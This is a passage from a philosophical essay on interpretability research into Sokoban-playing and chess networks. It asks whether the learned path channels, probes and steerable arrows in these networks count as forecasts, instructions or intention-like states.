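Another experiment is harder to explain as mere obstruction. Bush and colleagues built 200 more levels with a corridor that the agent could easily block. Without extra time, the agent solved none of them. The researchers added a single arrow, either for the agent's later step into the corridor or for pushing the near box out of the way. At the right layer and strength, the arrow let the agent solve levels it had failed. Adding it had a similar effect to giving the network the extra ticks it would normally have needed to produce that part of the plan.

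Taufeeque and colleagues ran a more demanding test on the FAR.AI network. They tried to change one move at a time in difficult ordinary levels, rather than in levels designed for steering. Altering the box arrows produced the intended push in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without causing an obvious deadlock. For the agent arrows, the corresponding figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

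So agent arrows were the easier kind to steer with in one network and the harder kind in the other. Both the networks and the tests differed. Bush and colleagues repeatedly altered a whole route in levels with a workable alternative, while Taufeeque and colleagues altered a single square in levels where the alternative might make little sense.

The altered box arrows seemed to work only when the new push did not lead to an obvious deadlock. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better route. An arrow at one square influences what happens there, but information at other squares can override it.

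AI systems have since recovered many of Bush and colleagues' findings. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI agents the research question and a trained network but withheld the results and internet access. On average the agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings, though not the growth of plans from both ends. (Stephen Chung is an author of both papers.)

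### From probes to path channels

A probe combines many numbers, so it can find information without showing how the network stores it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that many individual channels in the FAR.AI network stand for a direction of movement. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for every square of the board. When a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, a box on that square will at some point move right. Researchers can read the plan off such channels without training a probe.

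The researchers inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 of them as *path channels*. Twenty of these follow box movements, 10 follow the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 include channels that mark targets, channels that hold the next action, and 21 with no clear pattern.

Short-term path channels mostly concern the next ten steps, while long-term ones concern pushes roughly 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

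To test the classification, the researchers repeatedly erased what chosen channels had carried over from the past, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased the memory of a random 37 path channels, which lowered it by 41.3%. Memory in the path channels therefore matters much more than memory in the other channels, although the others also contribute.

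They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action and compared the results with the best-case results for probes from the 2024 paper.

| Edited component | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) conclude that the probes picked up some channels that correlate with the plan but don't drive behaviour. The result for agent movement supports this well, but for box movement the difference is about as large as the margins of error, so the probe did nearly as well as the channels. The agent channels may score lower than the box channels because they affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included times when it was.

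### How a path grows and retreats

The advantage of having individual channels is that researchers can look at the weights between them and see how activity in one affects another. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) simplify the calculation of a channel's value $h$ at a square to

$$h \approx o \cdot \tanh(\mu + i \cdot j)$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, and the network computes $i$, $j$ and $o$ from the board and from earlier activity on nearby squares. The values of $i$ and $o$ lie between −1 and 1, and $j$ lies between 0 and 1. When $j$ is near 0, it blocks the effect of $i$. When $o$ is negative, it reverses the sign of the result. The formula is an approximation because it leaves out changes in a further memory, the cell state, and replacing the carried-over cell state with its average lowers the network's performance by about 21%.

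A path starts from the objects on the board. The network's input weights activate box channels on a few squares leading away from each box, and on squares near each target from which a push would bring a box closer to the target.

*Plan-extension kernels* then lengthen these short segments. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolution applies around every square. If "box right" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, where the box would arrive. A backward kernel activates it at the square to the left, where the box could have come from. Other kernels connect different directions, which lets a path turn. These are weaker than the straight ones, so paths tend to continue straight until something stops them.

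These weights contain part of the rules of Sokoban, since they link a push to the square where the box ends up. Nobody programmed this into the network or trained it to predict the next board.

Each kernel covers 3×3 squares, so one convolution can move activity by only one square in any direction. But the network has several layers and runs each three times per action, which lets a path grow by several squares before the agent moves. Negative signals at targets and walls stop the path from growing further.

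The same kernels can undo a path. At a wall, $o$ is strongly negative, so activity arriving there becomes negative. The kernels pass this negative activity back along the path. This weakens the path, so another route can replace it. Where two directions remain active at the same square, the short-term channels suppress one another and the stronger one stays active, which the researchers call a *winner-takes-all* mechanism.

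A small example shows how these parts work together. The numbers and rules are invented and much simpler than the real ones. In this corner of a level, the agent can push the box right or down:

| box (A) | B | wall |
|---|---|---|
| C | wall | wall |
| D | wall | wall |
| target | wall | wall |

Pushing right leads to a dead end at B. Three pushes down bring the box to the target.

The example uses one channel for "push right" and one for "push down", and ignores turns. Both channels get a starting signal of 8 at A, because the box is there. "Push down" also gets 8 at D, because a push down from D puts a box on the target. At each update, the new number at a free square or the box's square is its starting signal plus half the sum of the previous numbers on the squares just before and after it in the channel's direction. The wall next to B stays at 0 until B becomes positive, then goes to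 −18 at the next update. The target and everything outside the drawing stay at 0.

| Update | Right: A | Right: B | Right: wall | Down: A | Down: C | Down: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | −18 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | −4 | −18 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 6 | −4 | −18 | 14 | 12 | 14 |

At update 2, the path from the box and the path from the target meet at C, which receives 4 from each. The two paths then strengthen each other. The path to the right reaches B and then the wall, and the negative number travels back along it. By update 4, B is negative, and by update 5, "push right" at the box has dropped from 10 to 6.

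The competition between directions then selects one route. If each channel subtracts the other's number at A, "push right" falls to 6 − 14 = −8 and "push down" falls to 14 − 6 = 8, so only the downward route is still active at the box.

The researchers tested both mechanisms in the real network. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels, and both routes stayed active instead of one displacing the other. In a large level with a dead end, they forced the negative activity at the wall positive. The network then failed to retreat and drew a route through the wall.

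They repeated the second test at points in 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. Making that activity positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative activity in short-term channels also comes from the competition between directions, which may explain the difference.

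### From the path to the next action

Besides box routes, the network needs a route for the agent. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it and move down, so one of the "agent down" channels copies the pattern of a "box down" channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which build the agent's path to the box.

Another four channels, one per direction, pick out the movement marked at the agent's current square. The network takes the highest value in each channel and spreads it over the whole board in four further channels. A small final network takes these as input and selects the action. The researchers could change the action in 98.9% of cases by editing the first four channels at the agent's square, and in 99.7% by editing the four spread-out channels. This confirms the last part of the route from plan to action,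 though high scores are unsurprising for channels so close to the output.

Suppose the agent in the worked example stands directly above the box. The downward arrow at A becomes an "agent down" signal at the agent's square, and the agent moves down and pushes the box to C. The next image shows the box and the agent in their new positions, and the input weights cancel the arrow at A. The arrows at C and D remain for the next two pushes.

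The network needs another mechanism when one box will move right from a square now and another will move down from the same square later. It stores the later push in a long-term channel, which doesn't compete with the channels for other directions. While the short-term "right" channel is active, it keeps $j$ low in the short-term "down" channel, so the stored push can't move there. After the first push, the "right" channel is no longer active at that square, $j$ rises, and the later push moves from the long-term channel into the short-term one.

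In the FAR.AI network, a stored arrow can last until the push it concerns, help produce that push, and then disappear. This makes the instruction reading much more plausible here than in Leela, where no state survives until the later move. But the arrow could still be a forecast that the network uses when it acts.

### Is it a search?

Bush and colleagues think their network's method resembles a search that runs from boxes and targets in parallel. They take the replacement of bad routes as a sign that it evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), however, concluded with low confidence that the FAR.AI network doesn't search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no separate value for each plan, and the extra time the network needed on a level didn't correspond to the amount of work the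 level takes A*, a standard search algorithm.

The mechanism they described a year later explains why both descriptions seem partly right. Routes compete and bad ones lose, but the competition is local, between numbers at particular squares. There is no sign of a step that computes a total score for each complete route.

The network normally prefers short routes, and Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) suspected that this is only because short routes connect sooner. They tested this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter. They still compare path activity to an estimate of how good a move is, because it carries both favorable and unfavorable information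 along a route.

The researchers also used this account to repair a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where path activity fades before the two ends can meet. They multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the paths by 1.2, and the network then solved a 40×40 version of the dead-end level that it had failed before. A larger increase could make the activity chaotic.

Four more networks trained from different random starting points have similar channels, extension kernels and competition, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run. This account doesn't yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen route.

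The length experiment also suggests that if the arrows describe a fact about the level, it is probably that a box can reach a target along the path they mark, not that this path is the shortest.

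## The view that these states describe the future

On the simplest account, an arrow on the Sokoban board describes what will happen to a box, and the information at h4 in the chess puzzle describes a later rook move. The states then have truth conditions but no satisfaction conditions, meaning that they can be true or false but contain nothing to carry out. Much of what the researchers do and write fits this view, though they don't argue for it as a philosophical position.

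### The case for description

Researchers identified these states by checking their accuracy. Bush and colleagues could label a square only after the agent had finished the level, because until then nobody knew which way a box would next leave that square, or whether one would. They then counted how often the probe was right. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) read channels directly, without a probe, but they also scored each channel as a predictor. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a channel is more active at a random square from which a box will move in the channel's direction than at a random square from which it won't. When they looked for path channels in four more networks, they labeled a channel only if it scored above 0.95. Accuracy is a sensible way to score a forecast, but an instruction isn't inaccurate just because nobody carries it out.

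When the arrows don't match what happens, the arrows usually change to fit. Bush and colleagues found that the network's routes often contain mistakes, far more in the agent's path than in the paths of boxes, and that the network almost always fixes them at later steps. The arrows come closer to what the agent will do even while the agent stands still and the board can't change. In the shopping example, the detective likewise corrects the list to fit the husband's purchases.

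This argument is weaker than it looks. If the arrows help to produce the agent's moves, later arrows should match those moves better whether they are descriptions, instructions or both. Similarly, if a shopper redrafts a shopping list several times before leaving home, the last draft will match the shopping better than the first because it is the one the shopper uses. Sokoban networks also solve more levels after a pause, so the routes improve by a standard other than the agent's own behaviour, but better instructions would have the same effect.

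The wording in the papers also gives this view some support. Bush and colleagues call the facts they probe for "predictions of future behavior", and on their definition an agent plans only if it evaluates possible actions by predicting their consequences. But in the same paper they treat all the arrows on a board together as the agent's plan, so their wording can't settle the question.

A better argument comes from a second use of the arrows. Besides choosing actions, the DRC estimates how much reward it will still collect. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer remaining route means less reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably makes this estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels. If this guess is right, the network uses the arrows as evidence about the future. The count is useful only if boxes will cross those squares, so an instruction to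 push them there would help only if it reliably indicated that the pushes would happen.

### Two standards of accuracy

If the states are descriptions, there must be a standard for whether they are true, and the chess and Sokoban studies use different ones. Jenner and colleagues score their chess probe against the best line of play, which is the right standard if the states describe the game tree. Bush and colleagues study Sokoban and score their probe against what the agent goes on to do, as they should if the states forecast the agent's own play.

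In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, the best line has the rook going to h4 on the 3rd move, so the probe is right if it picks h4. Suppose one scored it instead against the move Leela prefers once Black has captured the knight. The answer would be the same, because of the filter that kept only puzzles Leela solves. The two standards would disagree about a puzzle in which Leela finds the sacrifice and then prefers some other move to the mate:

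| Leela's preferred 3rd move | "h4", scored against the best line | "h4", scored against Leela's own play | Is the puzzle in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook to h4, with at least 50% | Right | Right | Yes |
| Some other move | Right | Wrong | No |

All the puzzles in the data belong in the first row, so the probe's accuracy supports both kinds of description equally. Separating them requires positions where Leela represents a win but doesn't play it.

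The forecast reading has a further problem in chess. In the probing experiment, Leela received one position and output its move probabilities, but nobody played the game on from there, so no rook move followed. The forecast therefore has to be something like "if Leela plays on from here and Black captures, Leela will move the rook to h4". This also assumes that Leela always plays the move it rates highest. If it picked moves at random according to its probabilities, it would play a move rated at 50% only half the time.

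In Sokoban, the agent does play on, and the correct label depends only on what it does. If it blunders and pushes a box left into a corner, the correct label for the square the box came from is "left". Bush and colleagues had to train new probes for each stage of the agent's training they studied, because the labels change as the agent learns to play differently. A fact about the level, such as which pushes can lead to a solution, does not depend on how well the agent plays.

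When the agent solves a level, the two standards give the same result for every push it makes, since each is part of a solution, but they can differ for pushes it doesn't make. In one of Taufeeque and colleagues' test levels, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first the network marks both routes. The "down" signal at the box is slightly stronger and suppresses the "right" signal, so the box goes down first. For a few ticks there is also a "down" arrow at the corner of the abandoned route, where the box would have turned down, but no box ever reaches that square.

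| Reading of the arrow at X | What has to be the case | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of own play | The agent will push a box down from X | No |
| Fact about the level | Pushing a box down from X can take it to the target | Yes |
| Conditional forecast | If a box is on X, the agent will push it down | Depends on how one understands "if" |

On Bush and colleagues' standard, the correct label for X is "never", and a probe that found the arrow would lose marks for it.

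Taufeeque and colleagues have some evidence that the channels regularly carry arrows like this one. They tried to reconstruct each channel's activity from the current board and the future movements of the agent and the boxes. For the box channels, the correlation between reconstructed and actual activity was 66%, compared with less than 20% when they used the current board alone. So most of the activity they could explain depends on the actual future movements. One reason they give for the unexplained activity is that the channels also represent plans that the network rejects.

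### If no box arrives

Taufeeque and colleagues give the third reading in the table in their abstract, where strong activity at a square means that if a box is on the square, the agent will push it in the channel's direction. Elsewhere they define the channels by where boxes do move in future, which is a plain forecast, and in a list of channels they write of squares from which a box "would" be pushed. These differences don't matter for their purposes, but they matter for the arrow at X, where the plain forecast is false and the conditional one may be true.

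Philosophers disagree about whether "if A, then B" is true when A is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) uses the example of someone who is told "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock" and doesn't touch it.

Suppose an "up" arrow on a square means "if a box leaves this square, it will go up." In the standard logic textbook account, a conditional "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. This works in mathematics, but it would make the arrows far too easy to get right. If no box ever reaches the square, an "up" arrow and a "down" arrow would both be true. In Bush and colleagues' data, roughly nine in ten squares have no box leaving them later, and most of these never hold a box, so a network could put random arrows on them without making a mistake.

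On Robert Stalnaker's account, the remark is true if the person gets a shock in a possible case where they touch the wire and everything else is as close as possible to how it really was. That depends on whether the wire is live. For X, the question is what the agent would do if a box were on that square. A researcher could put a box there, leave the hidden state alone and watch. But the closest case could also be one where the agent itself pushed the box right at the start, and then the network would have had a different plan all along. The two cases might give different answers.

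The probability theorist Bruno de Finetti proposed a third answer, which *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals Part I* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2020) develops. On his view, asserting "if A, then B" is like making a conditional bet. If A is true, the bet is won if B is true and lost if B is false. If A is false, the bet is off. The arrow at X would then be neither true nor false. The paper cites an experiment in which people judged conditionals "true", "false" or "neither", and their answers fitted de Finetti's proposal better than its rivals.

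This would change how one scores the Sokoban probes. At the second layer, 7% to 10% of the box arrows the probe finds in each direction are wrong. Bush and colleagues' figures for each direction and for "never" imply that about two-thirds of these are on squares that no box will leave again. Some of those squares hold a box that has reached its target and will stay there, so the arrows on them are false. Arrows on the other squares would no longer count as errors, because no box arrives there to make them true or false.

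But it would be odd to treat the arrow at X as void. While both routes are active, it strengthens the arrows next to it and so affects which route wins. To choose well, the network needs good information about both routes, including the one the box won't take. If the arrow at X has no truth value, it is hard to say what made it good information. Stalnaker's account provides an answer, as long as the agent would have pushed a box down from X. Reading the arrow as a description of a fact about the level provides a similar answer without asking what the agent would have done. So a defender of the descriptive view has reason to prefer one of these two readings to the plain forecast, at least while the network is still choosing.

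Some arrows are false even when read as conditionals ("when a box is here, it will get pushed"). In the levels without an agent, boxes were already on marked squares, but nothing could push them.

### Whether a forecast can be true yet

An older worry applies to any view on which a state is true because of the future. Aristotle asked in *De Interpretatione* whether "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* reconstructs the argument as follows. If the sentence is true today, the battle is already settled and nobody can prevent it. If it is false, the battle is already impossible. But the battle could go either way, so the sentence is neither true nor false. Aristotle still accepts that there either will or won't be a battle.

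Modern philosophers have several replies:

- Followers of William of Ockham hold that the sentence is true today if a battle will in fact take place, even though one might not have.
- Supervaluationists count it as true only if there is a battle in every possible future, and as false only if there is a battle in none. Otherwise it is neither.
- Patrick Todd, in *The Open Future* (2021), argues that such sentences are all false. "There will be a battle" and "There will be no battle" are then both false as long as the matter is open.

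In *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*, MacFarlane objects to Todd that once a sea battle is raging, it is hard to deny that someone who predicted it yesterday was right. The dispute arises only in what MacFarlane calls an indeterministic context, where the past and the laws of nature allow more than one future.

Chess against a free opponent is plausibly a case where the future is open. Even in the knight-sacrifice puzzle, where Black has only one reply, a human player who sees the mate coming might resign instead, and the rook would then never reach h4. Before Black decides, the plain forecast "the rook will go to h4" is neither true nor false for a supervaluationist, and false for Todd. For an Ockhamist, it depends on what Black will in fact do. The conditional forecast "if Black captures, Leela will play the rook to h4" is safer. If Leela always plays its highest-rated move, it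 has only one response to the capture, so the forecast doesn't depend on anyone's free choice.

Sokoban has no opponent, and the same action in the same position always has the same result. If the network's weights and starting state are fixed and it always takes its highest-rated action, the first board determines every later push. Only one future is then possible, and all these views agree on whether a forecast about it is true. Aristotle's problem therefore hardly affects forecasts about these agents, except in cases where the future is open, such as when the agent chooses its actions by a truly random process or a researcher is free to interfere halfway through, as in the steering experiments.

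Game-tree facts hold whatever anyone goes on to play. That makes them convenient for someone who wants the states to have definite truth values, but it isn't evidence that the network represents such facts.

### Prediction by a probe is not yet representation

An accurate probe shows only that a researcher can predict future moves from the network's activations. The case for description so far also depends on these states being about those moves, which doesn't follow from prediction. In a deterministic game with a fixed network, someone with enough computing power could predict every move from the first board, which shows where the walls, boxes and targets are but doesn't represent the agent's moves.

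A small probe reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a channel marks the targets. The agent seldom pushes a box off a target, because it loses a point for doing so, and the channel would therefore help a probe predict "never". The probe would give this channel some weight, even though the channel represents where the targets are and nothing about the future.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier Sokoban probes gave some weight to channels that were only spuriously correlated with the agent's future moves. They call what the probes found a predictive representation rather than a causal one.

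A defender of the descriptive view can reply that this is a problem with the probes, not the path channels. When researchers edit the box path channels, the agent's next action usually changes to match. If these channels were merely correlated with the agent's plans, editing them should not systematically change its actions.

Bush and colleagues' steering experiments also support this reply. To steer a box onto the long route, they added only one arrow on that route, at the box's starting square. In the examples they show, the probe then found a connected path along the rest of the route, so the network had filled in the remaining arrows to fit the new one. These are selected examples, but they suggest that other parts of the network use an arrow as information about where the box is going.

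The reply is weaker for chess, where researchers have only removed or corrupted the information about a future move. The chess probe's design gives the reply some support, because the probe has the same form as the attention head L12H12. Jenner and colleagues report that the part of the head's attention that comes from comparing two squares directly is enough to identify where the 3rd move lands. So the probe reads the information in much the same way as a component the network relies on.

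All these replies answer the objection that the evidence is merely correlational by showing that the network uses the states. In Sokoban, it uses them mainly to decide where to push. That makes it harder to maintain that the states have only truth conditions, because if putting a "right" arrow under a box usually makes the agent push it right, the arrow works as one would expect an instruction to work.

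## The view that these states are instructions

If putting a "right" arrow under a box usually makes the agent push the box right, perhaps the arrow is simply an instruction. On this view, the future-directed states have satisfaction conditions but no truth conditions. A "right" arrow on a square means "push the next box here to the right". If the agent pushes the box down instead, it has not followed the instruction, but the arrow was not false.

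### What training rewarded

Steering shows that behaviour follows the arrows, and the way the network learned suggests that their function is to guide behaviour. A DRC learns by trial and error. When its actions earn more reward than expected, training adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely. Nothing in this procedure compares an arrow with what later happens to the box and corrects the arrow if the two differ. Bush and colleagues had to make that comparison themselves to train their probes. So the network seems to have learned to form arrows because of the actions they led to.

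The timing during training fits this account. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the arrows and how many more of 1,000 levels the agent solved if it first stood still for five steps. The two measures rose together. In the FAR.AI network, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that the competition between directions had developed by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The arrows therefore appear early, along with a practical benefit. But many abilities improve early in training, so the timing doesn't prove that training kept the arrows because of this benefit.

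The argument also has a gap, because training corrects the DRC's estimate of future reward against the reward the agent later receives. If that estimate relies on the arrows, as Taufeeque and colleagues suspect, training selected the arrows partly for accuracy. That would be a reason to attribute truth conditions to them as well.

The same argument leads to a different conclusion in chess. Leela's developers trained the network to match the output of a tree search, one position at a time. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, the state at h4 could reduce the training error only by improving the network's move probabilities for that position or its estimate of who will win. The error didn't depend on whether anyone later moved the rook to h4. So if training kept this kind of state because of its effects, the relevant effect is a better first move or a better estimate, not a rook on h4.

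### Which outcome the arrows command

An instruction must be to do something in particular. The arrows could be instructions to take the agent's next step, move a box along its whole route, get a box onto a target, solve the level or simply get reward. An agent that plays well does all of these together, so normal play can't show which one the arrows are instructions to do.

The steering experiments help test this view. In the levels for steering boxes, three boxes start next to targets, and only the fourth can be pushed along either a short route or a long one. Bush and colleagues suppressed the short route at every step, but stopped adding the arrow for the long route once the agent had pushed the box off the arrow's square. In a successful trial, the agent pushed the box along the long route and solved the level.

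| Possible outcome | Does the steered agent achieve it? | Did steering change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The next push from the altered square | Yes | Yes |
| The long route | Yes | Yes |
| The box on its target | Yes | No |
| The level solved | Yes | No |
| As much reward as possible | No | Yes |

Reward is the easiest to rule out. In Taufeeque and colleagues' training setup, the agent earns 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 for each step. If the long route takes eight extra steps, the agent loses an extra 0.8. The steered agent therefore earns less reward than it could, even though it does exactly what one would expect from the altered arrows. Reward helps to explain why the network has arrows at all, but that doesn't make reward their content.

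The agent puts the box on its target and solves the level with or without steering. Changing the arrows changed how the box got there and not where it ended up, so the arrows seem to be about the way there. (This evidence has a limitation, because a trial in which the agent took the long route and then got stuck would count as a failure.)

That leaves the next step and the whole route, but neither quite fits a single arrow. An arrow can concern a push dozens of steps away, and the FAR.AI network has separate channels for the next action. An arrow also covers only one square, which is too little for a whole route. The most natural reading is that each arrow is an instruction for one push, and a chain of arrows is an instruction for a route.

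Each of these commands is conditional, since the agent can push a box from a square only if a box is there. The condition causes less trouble for instructions than it did for forecasts, because nobody has to decide whether an instruction was true. Someone told "if it rains, bring in the washing" hasn't disobeyed by leaving it out on a dry day.

### Whether the state lasts until the move

An instruction can guide an action only if it, or something it produces, lasts until the action is due. The chess and Sokoban networks differ most in this respect.

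The DRC keeps its hidden state from one action to the next, so a stored arrow can persist until its push is due and then help select the agent's action. The network also depends on what it has stored, since it solved far fewer levels when Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of the path channels. In a cruder test, they replaced the whole hidden state with its average at the start of every step, and the network solved no levels. This may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so the first test is more informative.

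Because the arrow persists, it is still present when the push is due and can guide it. But persistence alone doesn't make the arrow an instruction, since descriptions can persist too, and a network with only three ticks before each action would benefit from keeping any half-finished calculation. The way arrows disappear is also ambiguous. After each push, the new image of the board cancels the arrow for that push. This fits an instruction that has been carried out, but a forecast that the box will leave its square would also have to be removed once the box had left.

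Leela's state is not an instruction for later moves, because the version that Jenner and colleagues studied starts afresh from the current board each turn. The original version also received earlier board positions, but not its own earlier activations. If a researcher altered the state at h4 and Leela still chose the knight move, Black would capture as before, and the network would carry out the same calculation on the same new board. The alteration could not affect the 3rd move. In the DRC, by contrast, altering a stored arrow can change a push many steps later.

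The best argument that Leela's state can instruct moves beyond the first is that the same calculation happens again on the next turn. After Black captures, Leela computes from the new board that the rook should go to h4. Similarly, people don't need to leave themselves a note about a choice they will face tomorrow with the same information and preferences. On this view, the two passes through the network belong to one policy, and the state at h4 is an early part of carrying it out.

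This explains how Leela can follow a line of play without storing it, but in this account the earlier state does not help produce the rook move. The two passes agree because the same weights process closely related boards, just as two calculators of the same model give the same answer to a sum without either one sending the other instructions.

A defender could improve the reply by pointing to the board. The state at h4 helps to select the knight sacrifice, which changes the position, and the new position leads the next pass to the rook move. In this sense, the state helps to bring the rook to h4, even if the next pass has no access to that state. But it can do so only through the first move, and the information about the rook could simply be a reason why the first move is good. To show that the state directs play towards h4 in particular, researchers would need to insert a state about a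 different third move and see Leela choose a first move that prepares it, which they have not yet managed to do.

### How much the arrows resemble intentions

In people, the obvious example of a lasting state that guides later action is an intention. The philosopher Iwan Williams has looked for something similar in language models, in the paper *Intention-like representations in language models?*, and explains the approach in an interview, the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*. Williams lists five marks of an intention, drawing partly on the work of Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action:

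- **Directive function:** its job is to change the world, not to keep track of it.
- **Distality:** it can concern the distant future as well as the next moment.
- **Abstraction:** it can leave details open, like an intention to get a well-paid job.
- **Commitment:** it settles what to do among conflicting desires, and stays settled unless there is good reason to reconsider.
- **Planning:** it leads to further intentions about the means and rules out incompatible ones.

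Williams doesn't offer the five marks as an agreed definition, and thinks there may be no clear yes or no answer to whether a system has intentions. The result for language models was mixed, according to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page. Williams does not discuss Sokoban networks, so applying the marks to them extends Williams's work.

The evidence for directive function comes from steering. As for distality, the short-term and long-term path channels cover near and distant pushes. An arrow is only partly abstract, because it specifies the direction of a push but leaves open when the push will happen and how the agent will get to the correct side of the box. The arrows also take part in planning in something like Williams's sense. A route for a box leads to a route for the agent, and the network can reroute one of two boxes that it has routed to the same target.

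The competition between directions settles which way a box will go. One test of the network's commitment to that choice is whether it changes when a better option appears. Bush and colleagues built five levels in which they removed a wall after the first few steps, opening a shorter route for a box. The arrows switched to the new route in three levels and stayed with the old one in two. The researchers suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. Similarly, someone who has decided how to drive home doesn't reconsider at every junction. But walls never vanished during training, so the network may have kept the old routes only because it failed to respond to an unfamiliar event.

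The arrows do fairly well on this list, but that doesn't settle whether they are instructions. Williams points out that the more demanding marks presuppose directive function. A purely descriptive model of what the agent will do could also reach far ahead, leave out details and avoid contradictions.

### Dispositions and action values

Someone who thinks these states have no content can accept nearly all of the evidence so far. Railway points, the movable rails that send a train left or right, have everything that the arguments from steering, training and persistence rely on. Changing them changes the train's route, railways install them because of what they do, and once a signaller sets them, they stay set until the train arrives. But there is no need to say that points have a satisfaction condition, because we can describe them as an arrangement of metal that makes the train go left.

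An arrow might likewise be only a disposition, a state of the network in which the agent will tend to push a box down if one is on the square. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the path channels represent the "propensity" of a box or the agent to move in a certain direction. A sceptic would say that the channel's activity is the propensity rather than a representation of it. Further steering experiments can't refute this, because altering the physical basis of a disposition also changes behaviour.

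In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods for matching language models' internal features or circuits to beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile to give researchers what they need. This objection applies less to the Sokoban studies, because they check their labels against the agent's behaviour across many levels. But a sceptic could still ask what the word "instruction" adds once we know how the agent would behave in each situation.

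Another suggestion is that the arrows are action values. Taufeeque and colleagues compare path channels to a *Q function*, which gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain state and then plays on:

$$Q(s,a) = \text{expected total of future rewards after taking action } a \text{ in state } s$$

They see two similarities: path activity carries both good and bad news along a route, and its strength decides which route wins.

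This comparison doesn't by itself support the no-content view, because "pushing down here is worth 10.3" is a claim about the world that can be false. In *Directive Content*, Butlin (2021) points out that we lack an account of what makes a representation an instruction to perform an action rather than a description of the action as having a certain value. Butlin sets out a "Liberal View" that might seem to be the default answer, but argues that its attractions are less conclusive than they appear and that there is much to be said for a stricter view.

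We can at least check whether the path channels' activity behaves like a description of value. Suppose a level has one box left and no extra walking is needed. A route of 7 pushes earns 1 + 10 − 0.7 = 10.3, and a route of 13 pushes earns 1 + 10 − 1.3 = 9.7, so an accurate Q function would give the shorter route the higher value. But in the test with two partly drawn routes of these lengths, the longer route had the stronger activity and won. As Taufeeque and colleagues say, the channels don't record the penalty for each step. If the activity describes expected reward, it was wrong in this case and would tend to be wrong whenever length matters. And if the network estimates future reward by counting active squares, the strength of the activity doesn't serve as an amount of reward in that estimate either.

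A sceptic can therefore say that the arrows have strengths but don't represent values. All that would matter is which direction is stronger, and a number used only for that comparison needn't represent an amount of anything. This is probably the best version of the no-content view for Sokoban, because it fits the mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues found. They, however, describe the path channels as the network's learned value function and call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

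### Ward's test

We need a test that distinguishes instructions from mere causes, such as railway points. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) proposes one. The challenge comes from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asked what a state has to do within a system to count as a representation. Ward notes that most answers concern states that carry information about the world, and looks for one that works for states that shape what a system does.

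Ward starts from the premise that some states affect behaviour without representing anything. The heart's contractions reliably distribute oxygen, but they don't command the blood to do so. When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, and the causal process explains this without any need for an instruction. Ward calls such states *triggers*. By contrast, a single state in a monkey's premotor cortex, which prepares movements, can lead to grasping through different finger movements, depending on the object and the hand's starting position. Saying that the state represents grasping helps explain how the monkey succeeds under such varied conditions.

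A state passes Ward's test if it meets two requirements:

- It makes a *specific* contribution to an outcome, so that fine-grained changes in the state produce fine-grained changes in the outcome. Brain states that maintain balance contribute to throwing a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because they contribute to all sorts of other actions too.
- It is *decouplable* from any particular behaviour, meaning that it could bring about the same outcome by different behaviours. It needn't ever actually do so.

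Railway points fail the test because they can send the train left in only one way. Ward doesn't apply the test to artificial networks, but it gives different results for different parts of the DRC.

The channels for the next action look like triggers. Strong activity in the "down" channel makes the agent step down, and that activity has no other way of producing the step. Editing these channels changed the agent's action almost every time. They are therefore the worst candidates for instructions on Ward's test, even though they control behaviour more reliably than the other states.

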